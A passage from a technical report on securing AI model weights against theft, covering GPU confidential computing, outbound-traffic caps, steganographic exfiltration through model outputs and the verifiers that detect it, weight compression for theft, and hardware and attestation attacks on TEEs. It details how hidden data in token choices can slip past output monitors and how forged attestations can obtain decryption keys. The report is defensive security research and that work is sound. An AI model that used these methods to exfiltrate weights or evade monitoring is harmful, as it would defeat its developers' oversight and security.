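Gu and colleagues also looked for leaks along six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. Commands were encrypted, but the host could read and alter some of the information that controls their order. The timing of some transfers revealed their size, and the host could tamper with the signals that report when the GPU has finished erasing memory. None of these weaknesses exposed weights. The path that carries weights was the hardest to examine because the CUDA software is closed, so they rated its security as unknown. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

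### Several GPUs and the Blackwell generation

Nvidia's first software releases allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, which limited each machine to 80 gigabytes of GPU memory with the H100 version that Gu and colleagues tested. A later mode, Protected PCIe, let several GPUs work together but left the NVLink connections between them unencrypted, because encryption would have slowed those connections.

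The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink traffic. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on eight B200 GPUs with this encryption on. They did not measure traffic between servers, which they describe as structurally harder to handle in confidential mode. This gap matters for very large models, which operators may spread across multiple servers.

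PCIe transfers have changed less. Blackwell was supposed to let the GPU access the confidential virtual machine's memory directly, using the TDISP and IDE standards. But Gu and colleagues report that driver version 590 still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that the Linux kernel gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication only in February 2026. In a paper dated June 2026, Asad and Grunseid found that a newer driver still used staging buffers.

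### How much speed it costs

The performance lost to confidential mode depends heavily on the software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured losses of around 20 percent on one Hopper GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured losses from almost nothing to about 48 percent when running language models on Blackwell. The highest loss came with software that sent every command to the GPU separately.

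| Hardware and task | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One H100, Mistral-7B | 17.7% |
| One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% |
| One B200, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34–39% |
| One B200, 72-billion-parameter model, adapted software | About 0–6.5% |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, the same model | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

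Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, so they probably have a commercial interest in reporting small slowdowns. But their comparisons were careful: they ran each test with and without protection on the same machine, and they traced the slowdowns to specific causes.

Confidential mode hardly slows the calculations. Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from communication with the host. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, producing one token for each conversation required about 185 commands, so the delays added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the series of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a simplified test, this cut the time per step from 2.41 times the unprotected time to 1.04 times.

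Standard software also lost time because the GPU had to wait while each new token was copied back to the host. Moving this copying into a separate process removed nearly all of the delay. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), another study of Blackwell, also traces the losses to transfers between CPU and GPU, and finds that these transfers slow Blackwell relatively more than Hopper.

The overhead of encrypting NVLink is harder to optimise away, because encryption reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18 percent. The effect on a service depends on how the operator divides the model among GPUs. If several GPUs share the work of each attention layer (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another), they have to exchange results constantly. In one test of this arrangement, the performance loss grew from 9 to 14.5 percent as prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different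 model, divided so that the GPUs did not share these layers, the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent over the same range.

Loading is also much slower. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 without protection. This hardly matters for a model that stays loaded for days. It also doesn't delay a thief inside the confidential virtual machine for long, because eight GPUs could send back a terabyte in about 12 to 36 seconds if they all sustained these speeds at the same time.

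With well-adapted software, speed is no longer a strong reason to leave weights unprotected when serving a model from a single server. For training, a loss of 10 to 13 percent could still be expensive. Neither benchmark tested whether the protection keeps attackers out.

### What still has to be trusted

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. Confidential computing makes it smaller, but in Nvidia's design it still includes the CPU and everything inside the confidential virtual machine. Some research designs remove the CPU from the trusted computing base by placing the trusted execution environment (TEE) entirely inside the accelerator.

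| Must this be trusted? | Ordinary server | Nvidia's design | TEE only in the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Yes | No | No |
| The host's administrators | Yes | No | No |
| CPU and its firmware | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operating system and drivers in the virtual machine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accelerator and its firmware | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whoever controls the release of the key also has to be trustworthy in every case.

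The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* criticises Blackwell because its memory isolation and code verification depend on a CPU TEE instead of being under the accelerator's control. Gu and colleagues' analysis of Hopper shows that an attacker who takes over the confidential virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine has full rights to configure the GPU. Researchers have found many flaws in two CPU TEEs, SEV-SNP and TDX. Wang and colleagues surveyed 51 research designs and found that 42 also rely on a CPU TEE.

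At SL5, the standard calls for accelerators that can deny the host access to their memory whatever the host's software does, and that run only authorised code. It also criticises commercial products for excluding physical attacks from their threat models.

Its third objection concerns "composition attacks", in which an attacker gets data out by combining operations that are each permitted. A program might be allowed to copy data within the accelerator's memory and to send the contents of an output buffer to the host. An attacker could use the first operation to move weights into the buffer and the second to send them out. The standard suggests two remedies. A developer could merge the model's operations into a few fixed programs and verify that no combination of them exports weights, or the accelerator could check the whole sequence of operations before running it, as in a research design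 called Ascend-CC.

### Designs that leave the host out

Ascend-CC (2024) is a design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators that removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GUARDAIN*, describe what appears to be a later version of it, and tested it on an Ascend 910A by changing the chip's firmware. In GuardAIn, the host's software still prepares each job but never handles the weights in readable form:

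1. The developer and the user each agree on keys with the accelerator, after checking its attestation. They send the encrypted model and data through the host.
2. The accelerator removes the host's access to the memory that holds them, and only then decrypts anything.
3. Before the model runs, the accelerator checks the list of tasks that the host has prepared. If the host has slipped in an extra task, such as copying the weights back to host memory, the check should detect it.
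4. The accelerator runs the model and encrypts the results before it gives the host access to that memory again.

In the third step, the accelerator's firmware can determine which part of the accelerator's memory a task would copy, which a gate on the PCIe link cannot do.

GuardAIn slowed inference by 0.91 percent with a very small model of 125 million parameters, and by 0.028 percent with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In two training tests, the overhead was at most 0.16 percent. Programmers could keep using PyTorch, a standard AI framework, without changing their code. These results are promising, but the largest language model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Dhar and colleagues also leave side channels out of scope. Each accelerator can serve only one customer at a time, though this would matter little to a developer that fills whole accelerators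 with its own model.

An earlier design, IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), went further by building the protection into the chip. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team mostly from Microsoft and the British chipmaker Graphcore added ITX to Graphcore's GC200 accelerator. The additions took up less than 1 percent of the chip and included circuits that encrypt and decrypt data as fast as the PCIe link can carry it.

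ITX relies on Graphcore's compiler, which turns a model into a program for the chip and, unusually, plans every calculation and data transfer in advance. The developer can therefore approve one fixed program that specifies exactly what will leave the chip, and the host can't add commands later. On an Nvidia GPU, the host's software directs the work while the model runs, so the developer has to trust that software.

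Vaswani and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 5 percent when training standard neural networks on a development board. Their prototype did not encrypt the links between accelerators, and it kept the component that holds the chip's identity in a separate package, so someone with physical access could attack either connection. They say later chips could fix both problems.

The design is also difficult to scale because each GC200 has only about 900 megabytes of on-chip memory. Holding a terabyte of weights there would take more than 1,100 chips, and a smaller number would have to keep fetching encrypted weights from outside memory. Dhar and colleagues also object that the fixed program rules out interactive AI software and that the design needs extensive hardware changes. Vaswani and colleagues, however, stress that they left the chip's computing cores and memory system unchanged.

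A developer can't add either design to its accelerators without the manufacturer's help. If GuardAIn worked on other chips, it would be quicker to adopt than the other design, because its prototype needed new firmware and software but no new circuits. Dhar and colleagues argue that it could work on any accelerator that runs models as a list of tasks, including GPUs and TPUs, but they tested it only on the Ascend chip. Features that need new circuits take years to develop, so the SL5 standard urges AI companies to approach chipmakers while they are still planning a new generation of chips.

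## Can a cap on outbound data make theft too slow?

Gates and confidential computing are meant to keep an intruder away from readable weights. An outbound cap is meant for the case where they fail. It limits how many bits per second can leave the protected area, so even an intruder with a complete copy of the weights needs a long time to get it out. The basic arithmetic is:

time = size of the weights in bits ÷ (cap × share of the cap the thief can use unnoticed)

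If the thief can use the whole cap, sending out a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, 93 days at 1 megabit per second and 2.5 years at 100 kilobits per second. A thief who can use only a tenth of the cap, because the stolen data has to be hidden in legitimate traffic, needs ten times as long.

The value of the delay depends on what happens in the meantime. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a leak that takes hours may be over before anyone reacts. If it takes days or weeks, the developer's security team has a chance to find and stop it. If it takes months or years, the model may be obsolete before the thief has all of it.

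Rinberg and colleagues also describe a thief who takes a small slice of the weights from each of 10,000 servers at once. If each server had its own cap of 1 megabit per second, the servers together could still send out a terabyte in about 13 minutes. The cap therefore has to apply at a boundary that all the servers share.

A cap on outbound data does almost nothing to protect the key to encrypted weights, because a 256-bit key can be sent out in under 3 milliseconds even at 100 kilobits per second.

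### Weight Enclaves

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* makes a cap on outbound data one of its main defences. It describes a network for developing, training and internally using a model, with no connection to the outside world. Within this network, Weight Enclaves hold only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as systems for training, inference and research into the model's inner workings.

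The cap is part of control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", which the standard adapts from a NIST catalogue. Hardware must hold the outbound flow from a Weight Enclave to a fixed maximum, so that the limit applies even if nobody notices the theft. Operators also monitor traffic for unusual volumes and hidden data. The standard doesn't specify the maximum, so each organisation sets its own based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

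SC-7(10) depends on the stated assumption that the model is "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If that is false, the organisation needs other controls.

The cap also makes it harder to move weights for legitimate reasons. Each Weight Enclave has to fit in one facility, and enclaves can't connect directly to each other over a network. Any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. This could rule out training one model across several sites, which some operators now do. The standard lists this as an open question. Its one suggestion, which is speculative, is for the sites to exchange training updates once a day on physical media.

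### How much data has to leave?

For a large public service, the assumption behind SC-7(10) can easily fail. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models a service that sends ten pages of text to each of 100 million users a day, or about 3 terabytes in total. The paper's hypothetical model has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes, so the service sends out nearly as much data every day as the model contains. If each user also received one image, the total would be about 150 terabytes a day.

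An operator can reduce the amount of data that has to cross the boundary. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) write in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that chat services often send each token in its own package with around 200 bytes of formatting. The token needs only about 4 bytes, so the operator could send bare tokens across the boundary and add the formatting outside. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the language model from the systems that produce images and speech, which would leave mostly text to cross the boundary. They also mention compressing the answers, an idea they credit to Greenblatt (2024).

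A public service still needs a fairly high cap, but an outside thief can't use all of it because they receive only the answers sent to accounts they control. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could run up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of users, without attracting attention, and could use a tenth of each answer for hidden data. The thief could therefore use 0.02 percent of the service's output. At that rate, stealing the 3.6-terabyte model would take about 16 years through text alone, four months if each user also received a daily image, and six days if they received half an hour of speech as well.

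These estimates are rough, but they show that a cap's effect depends heavily on the thief's share of the traffic. A tight cap on a text service could make theft very slow, but a thief could hide far more data in the traffic of a service with speech or video.

The assumption is easier to meet for internal research. A cap of 1 megabit per second lets through about 31,000 tokens a second, much more than a research team could read. But 10,000 AI agents each sending 50 tokens a second across the boundary would need 16 megabits per second, enough to move a terabyte out in under six days.

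The SL5 standard therefore suggests sending less data out. Operators could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combine results before releasing them, or keep systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. The protected model could also send out only high-level plans for experiments and leave less capable models outside to run them. With these measures a low cap looks workable, though researchers would have to organise much of their work around it.

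### Compressing the weights before stealing them

A thief can also shorten the transfer by making the file smaller. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed model has to work well and run efficiently straight away. A thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later. Brown and colleagues tested how much this helps:

1. They split each layer's weights into small groups.
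2. They built a codebook of typical groups by k-means clustering, which sorts similar groups together, and replaced each group with a reference to its nearest entry.
3. They compressed the remaining errors in the same way, for one to four rounds, and stored a scaling factor for each group.
4. To recover the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the codebooks and trained the model further, first on general text and then on examples of following instructions.

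The table gives the results for two small open models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and guessing scores about 25 percent on it. The text loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| Compressed and repaired | 2.03 | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| Compressed and repaired | 1.15 | 54.9 | 3.69 |
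| Compressed and repaired | 0.58 | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| Compressed and repaired | 3.01 | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| Compressed and repaired | 2.26 | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| Compressed and repaired | 1.52 | 48.5 | 3.22 |

For the smaller model, the repair took training on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data. The same training on random weights produced a model that scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file must have kept most of the model's knowledge.

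These tests don't fully support Brown and colleagues' claim of 16 to 100 times compression "with minimal trade-offs". At 1.15 bits, the smaller model's file shrank about 14 times and its MMLU score barely fell, but its text loss rose by 0.41, meaning it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average. The larger model lost 22 points on MMLU at 1.52 bits, though it had only 50 million tokens of repair training and more might have helped.

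They also suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, might be compressed by a factor of 160, to 0.1 bits per weight. They based this estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test whether the model still worked. By the same measure, larger models seemed easier to compress, so the results for small models may understate how much a thief could compress a frontier model.

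If a developer already stores its weights at 8 bits, the thief gains half as much. For a model with a trillion weights, and a thief who can use the whole cap, the times become:

| Stolen file | Size | 1 Gbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 100 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per weight | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 2.5 years |
| 1.15 bits per weight | 144 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days | 4.4 months |
| 0.1 bits per weight (untested) | 12.5 GB | Under 2 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

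A developer that wants a cap to remain effective for years should therefore base it on the smallest useful version of the model. If that version uses 1.15 bits per weight, the cap must be about one-seventh as high to give the same delay.

Brown and colleagues also estimate the chance of escaping detection, as (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the chance of discovery each day and *T* is the number of days. They set *p* at 0.1 percent and compression at 32-fold, both of which are assumptions. In their text-only case, compression shortens the theft from 6,000 days to 188 and raises the thief's chance of finishing from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent. In the test closest to 32-fold, 28-fold compression lowered the smaller model's MMLU score by eight points. Compressing the weights also takes computing work on the compromised servers, which might give the thief away.

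They tried three defences:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** They trained a model with a penalty for similarities between the rows of its weight tables. This raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 percent.
- **Changing the weights during the theft.** The server regularly transforms some of the weights in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged, so pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found a way to undo much of this for a single layer. Rebuilding the whole model was much harder, so the defence may still cost a thief some effort.
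- **Marking the weights.** They hid a code for the time and place of the copy in one layer, where it survived ordinary further training. They did not test deliberate removal. A mark can help identify a stolen copy but doesn't slow the theft.

### Checking answers for hidden data

The other way to slow a thief is to reduce the share of the cap they can use. An intruder who controls an inference server can use steganography, which means hiding data in normal-looking answers. Whenever several words would fit, the choice between them can carry part of the stolen file. Filters that look for strange text can miss this because every word is plausible.

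Rinberg and colleagues instead check whether the server picked each token by the normal procedure. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a seed. Someone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the server should have picked.

In this design, a gateway logs each prompt, answer and seed, and a separate verification server checks a random sample. The server can process a whole answer in one pass, which takes much less computing than generating it. The selection must be kept secret from the intruder, because someone who knew which answers the server would check could hide data in the others.

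Even the output of a server that hasn't been compromised doesn't always match the prediction. Graphics chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing, and this can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, rounding could affect about 2 percent of tokens. An intruder can hide data in the choice between nearly tied tokens.

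The verification server estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token with that seed. It accepts likely tokens as "safe". An unlikely token is "suspicious" if it is among the model's top choices before the random numbers are applied, and "dangerous" if it is not. The number of acceptable tokens at each position gives an upper limit on how much data an attacker can hide in an answer.

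Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they limited the data a thief could hide in the output to less than 0.5 percent of what the tokens could otherwise carry, so theft would take at least 200 times as long. If a service sends out about one terabyte a day, stealing its one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

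The paper gives inconsistent false positive rates, below 1 in 100 in the abstract and 1 in 10,000 in the main text. Even at the lower rate, a 500-token answer would have about a 5 percent chance of containing at least one honestly generated token that the check flags as dangerous. At the higher rate, nearly every such answer would contain one. At either rate, a large service would have too many alarms to investigate them all.

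Rinberg and colleagues left it to operators to decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) tested a simple rule that raises an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. The rule flagged nearly every honest stream of 250 answers, because rounding differences sometimes produced such tokens. It also missed every stream from an attacker who did not know the seed. That attacker hid data by choosing among the model's top few tokens, which the check classed as suspicious at worst. Warr also worked on the original method.

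Their replacement builds up evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by:

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

*A* is 1 if the answer contains a token that differs from the prediction by more than a set margin, and 0 otherwise. *q* is a cautious estimate of how often this happens in honest answers. λ is a weight fixed before the answer arrives. The score tends to rise only if mismatches occur more often than *q*. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues average seven such scores with different margins and raise the alarm when the average reaches 200. This keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts, provided the prompts and the server setup stay like those used to estimate *q*.

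The new test caught every stream from the attacker without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged an honest stream. An attacker who knows the seed can do better by changing tokens only where the choice between tokens is close. On the model Qwen3-32B, the test still caught every such stream that hid about 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest mismatches on that model were more varied.

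Verification can therefore greatly slow the leak but not stop it, and the remaining leak grows with the size of the service. Cankaya and colleagues convert the result from Rinberg and colleagues into a leak of about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits per second, enough for a terabyte in under three days. This assumes that every GPU is busy and that the thief controls and receives all the answers. A thief with 0.2 percent of the accounts would get 80 kilobits per second and need about three years for the terabyte, or five and a half months if the weights were compressed to 1.15 bits each.

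The method also needs a trustworthy verification server with its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping that server almost completely disconnected. Their check does not prevent distillation, which works even when the model's answers have not been tampered with.

### Rate limiters, data diodes and the Secure Gateway Device

SC-7(10) doesn't prescribe a device for the cap. The simplest choice would be a link that can't exceed it, such as an old serial connection running at around 100 kilobits per second. An operator could also use a dedicated chip that counts outgoing bytes and holds back any excess. The chip would be easier to adjust, but an attacker who could change its settings could raise the cap.

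A data diode lets data through in one direction only. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a detector at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back. Operators could use one to bring prompts, code and training data into a protected area without opening a way out. Ordinary network connections send back confirmations that data has arrived, and an intruder could hide information in them. With a diode, the sender gets no confirmations, so it has to add error correction or send the data more than once. The model's answers still need a separate way out, where the operator would put the cap.

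A cap limits the volume of traffic but doesn't remove data hidden in its format or timing. In a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Cankaya and colleagues propose a "Secure Gateway Device" that would sit between a data centre's accelerators and the outside world and remove some of this hidden data. They designed it to help inspectors check compliance with an AI treaty, so that neither the data centre's operator nor the inspectors would have to trust the other side's processors.

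The device would treat outgoing traffic in three ways:

1. It replaces details that a sender can normally choose freely, such as connection numbers, and sets unused bytes to zero. The operator and the inspectors generate any random values together, so neither side can hide a message in them.
2. It stores packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most information hidden in their timing.
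3. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors, who can later demand the original data and check it.

Optical splitters let each side watch what the other side's equipment sends. A developer protecting its own weights could trust its own equipment and leave out much of this setup, but still use the cleaning steps.

Some hidden channels would remain. An operator could fake hardware failures and encode data in the point where each answer breaks off, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about 1 kilobit a day. The choice of tokens is a far larger problem and accounts for their worst case of 40 megabits per second. They suggest making the model's calculations exactly repeatable, so that an operator could not disguise hidden data as innocent mismatches.

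The device was still a design in April 2026. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Their software simulation handled only about 39 megabits per second, but other researchers have built similar traffic cleaners that run at 100 gigabits per second.

A cap on the network also doesn't limit data that leaves by other routes, such as radio emissions or signals on power cables. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that defenders don't have to close these routes completely. At 5 kilobits per second, stealing a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take over three years. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years, or around seven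 if the thief compressed it to 1.15 bits per weight.

Accepting a leak of a few kilobits per second makes the defence much cheaper. The capacity of a channel depends on its range of frequencies and on how strong the signal is compared with the noise. Defenders can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and add noise with jammers. To hold a 1-gigahertz radio channel to 1 kilobit per second, they would have to keep the signal more than a million times weaker than the noise. MIRI estimates that the parts for such defences would cost less than 1 percent as much as the computers they protect. The estimate is based on a three-week literature review rather than a working installation.

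The argument also comes from treaty verification, where a cheating government loses if inspectors catch it once, whereas a thief may not care about being discovered after taking the weights. A rate of 5 kilobits per second is also more than enough to send out a decryption key, so MIRI's approach would work best if the developer also kept the encrypted weights out of the thief's reach.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

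Anthropic has adopted a version of this idea. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the secure environments that hold its weights, among more than 100 security measures. The controls limit the rate of outbound traffic, and security systems can block the traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

Anthropic gave no figure for the limit and did not say whether hardware enforces it. It expected to reach a point "over time" where a thief who had compromised much of the company's systems would still find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, but it did not claim that the limit was already low enough. This approach gives less certainty than the fixed physical cap in the SL5 standard because it depends on detecting the theft, and a patient thief could try to stay below the level that looks unusual.

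The controls had a more immediate benefit. Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why before it could limit that traffic, and it said this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

In the full report on these measures, Anthropic called the bandwidth controls "experimental" and described them as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary. The controls were part of a security standard meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that process weights. The standard did not cover state attackers who specifically target Anthropic, or insiders with that access.

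## Can an attacker break the hardware protection itself?

Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly broken the trusted execution environments (TEEs) that confidential computing relies on, in some cases with less than $200 of equipment. Most of these attacks targeted the server's CPU rather than the accelerator, and most required physical access to the machine. None of them copied a frontier model's weights, and they mainly threaten the keys and attestations that determine which machines receive the weights.

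### Listening on the PCIe link

The 2021 Hermes attack showed that someone who records the packets sent between a host and its GPU over an ordinary PCIe link can rebuild a neural network from them, including exact copies of the weights, without leaving a trace in the system's logs. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that this works because the packets contain memory addresses, and because AI software usually loads a model's layers in order into large unbroken blocks of memory. They repeated the attack in simulation and got a perfect copy of a small network that sorts inputs into two classes.

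Link encryption, which is part of Nvidia's confidential mode, stops this kind of eavesdropping. Jain and colleagues claim that most AI services run without this mode because it slows them by 10 to 20 percent, but they give no figures on how many use it. The encryption also covers only traffic between GPUs connected by Nvidia's own links, which span at most one rack. Operators have to encrypt the traffic between racks separately.

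In December 2025, PCI-SIG, the industry body that maintains PCIe, disclosed three flaws in IDE, the standard for encrypting the link. The flaws could lead a device to accept packets that are out of order, out of date or a reply to a different request, which weakens the guarantee that an accelerator receives exactly what the host sent. They don't reveal the encryption key, so a thief couldn't just use them to read the weights as they cross the link. An attacker needs physical or similarly low-level access to the link, and the flaws have low official severity scores. Nvidia's drivers did not yet rely on IDE in mid-2026, so the flaws matter more for systems that have adopted the standard.

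### Attacks on the server's memory

The memory modules that hold a CPU TEE's encrypted data plug into sockets on the motherboard, so an attacker can fit a small circuit board called an interposer between a module and its socket. An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory has no such socket, but in Nvidia's design an attacker who breaks the CPU's TEE can also get around the GPU's protection.

The first of these attacks, BadRAM, didn't need an interposer. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) describes how an attacker with one-time access to a memory module can make two addresses lead to the same memory cells, then use the second address to get at protected data. The attack broke the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including a check for duplicate addresses when the server starts.

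Battering RAM (2025), partly by the same researchers, got past that check with an interposer that behaves normally during startup and creates duplicate addresses later. According to Intel, the attack let an attacker read and write memory protected by SGX, an older Intel TEE that shields individual programs. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, said the attack showed that the hardware was still exposed after the BadRAM fixes.

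WireTap (2025), from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observed the memory traffic. It exploited the deterministic memory encryption in server CPUs, where the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. An attacker who knows some of the data can build a dictionary of encrypted values and use it to recognise secrets. Intel's earlier version of SGX for PCs avoided this by changing the encryption with every write, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). But that version could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel dropped the safeguard to support up to a terabyte on servers.

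In *TEE.fail*, the same group (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to newer servers with DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but the group used second-hand equipment and simple soldering irons. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that had every security update. They also extracted signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's latest server chips, despite a new AMD feature meant to hide encrypted memory from attackers.

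TEE.fail requires both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an estimate of three minutes for the attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15 minutes. The equipment could monitor only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so the attack is much better suited to stealing a key than a terabyte of weights.

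In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published a successor, *DDRop*. They built an interposer that makes some writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the encryption doesn't show how recent the data is. On Intel's TDX, they used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestations. The effects on AMD's SEV-SNP were more limited. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory, which made them easier to notice. The DDRop interposer is a compact board that runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes.

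The equipment is cheap, going by figures from SecurityWeek, Chuang and colleagues, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*:

| Attack | What it broke | Equipment | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Outside the threat model |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Outside the threat model |
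| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Outside the threat model |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Outside the threat model |

Owners can't fix the deterministic encryption on servers they already have. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update to the CPU's microcode, its lowest-level software, could not change how the encryption works. Recent Xeon processors have a mode that also checks memory integrity. Intel says this mode can help against attacks that use duplicate addresses, but it doesn't make the same claim for attacks like WireTap, which only read memory traffic.

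### Why one attestation key matters beyond one machine

An attacker who extracts an attestation key from one genuine CPU can sign a false report that a different, unprotected computer is running the developer's approved program inside a TEE. If the key service accepts reports signed with any genuine chip's key, it will send that computer the key that decrypts the weights.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated most of this chain on real software. Their forged Intel reports passed the standard checks. They could also pass off an Nvidia attestation from someone else's computer as their own, so they ran GPU workloads without a TEE while appearing to use Nvidia's confidential mode. They did this on applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX, and did not try to obtain a commercial model's weights.

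A thief using this method would not need physical access to the developer's servers, because they could buy a server of an accepted type and extract its attestation key. They would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key service, but an intruder in the developer's cloud account might have both.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers all keep the same master key inside SGX. They extracted a key from one of these TEEs and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network, rather than forging an attestation. A developer that encrypts every copy of its weights with one data key runs a similar risk, since one compromised server could expose all the copies. Using a different data key for each site would limit the damage, but a thief needs only one complete copy to run the model.

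The simplest defence is for the key service to accept only a list of CPUs that the developer knows are in a secure place. A key from any other server is then useless. Chuang and colleagues recommend such a list or a check of the machine's location. A developer that owns its servers can make the list by recording each CPU's identity when it installs the machine.

The check is harder with rented servers, because an ordinary attestation doesn't show where a machine is. *Physical integrity*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes how anyone can download the firmware that Google publishes for its confidential virtual machines and run it at home on an Intel server. The resulting attestation looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Intel has published a method for a data-centre operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular CPU, but the software wasn't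 yet available when the post appeared.

A list of approved CPUs also doesn't prevent every kind of impersonation. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could let a client check a genuine server but divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A key service that sends keys over such a connection might have the same problem. The reference design described earlier should be harder to attack this way, because the data key is encrypted so that only a private key kept inside the attested TEE can decrypt it.

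### Attacks that need only software

Two attacks from 2026 broke AMD's protection without physical access to the server. The first, Fabricked, exploits how the CPU's internal connections route memory traffic during startup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, it gives a malicious cloud company full read and write access to a confidential virtual machine's memory. It can also forge attestations. The attack needs no code inside the victim's virtual machine and worked every time in the researchers' tests.

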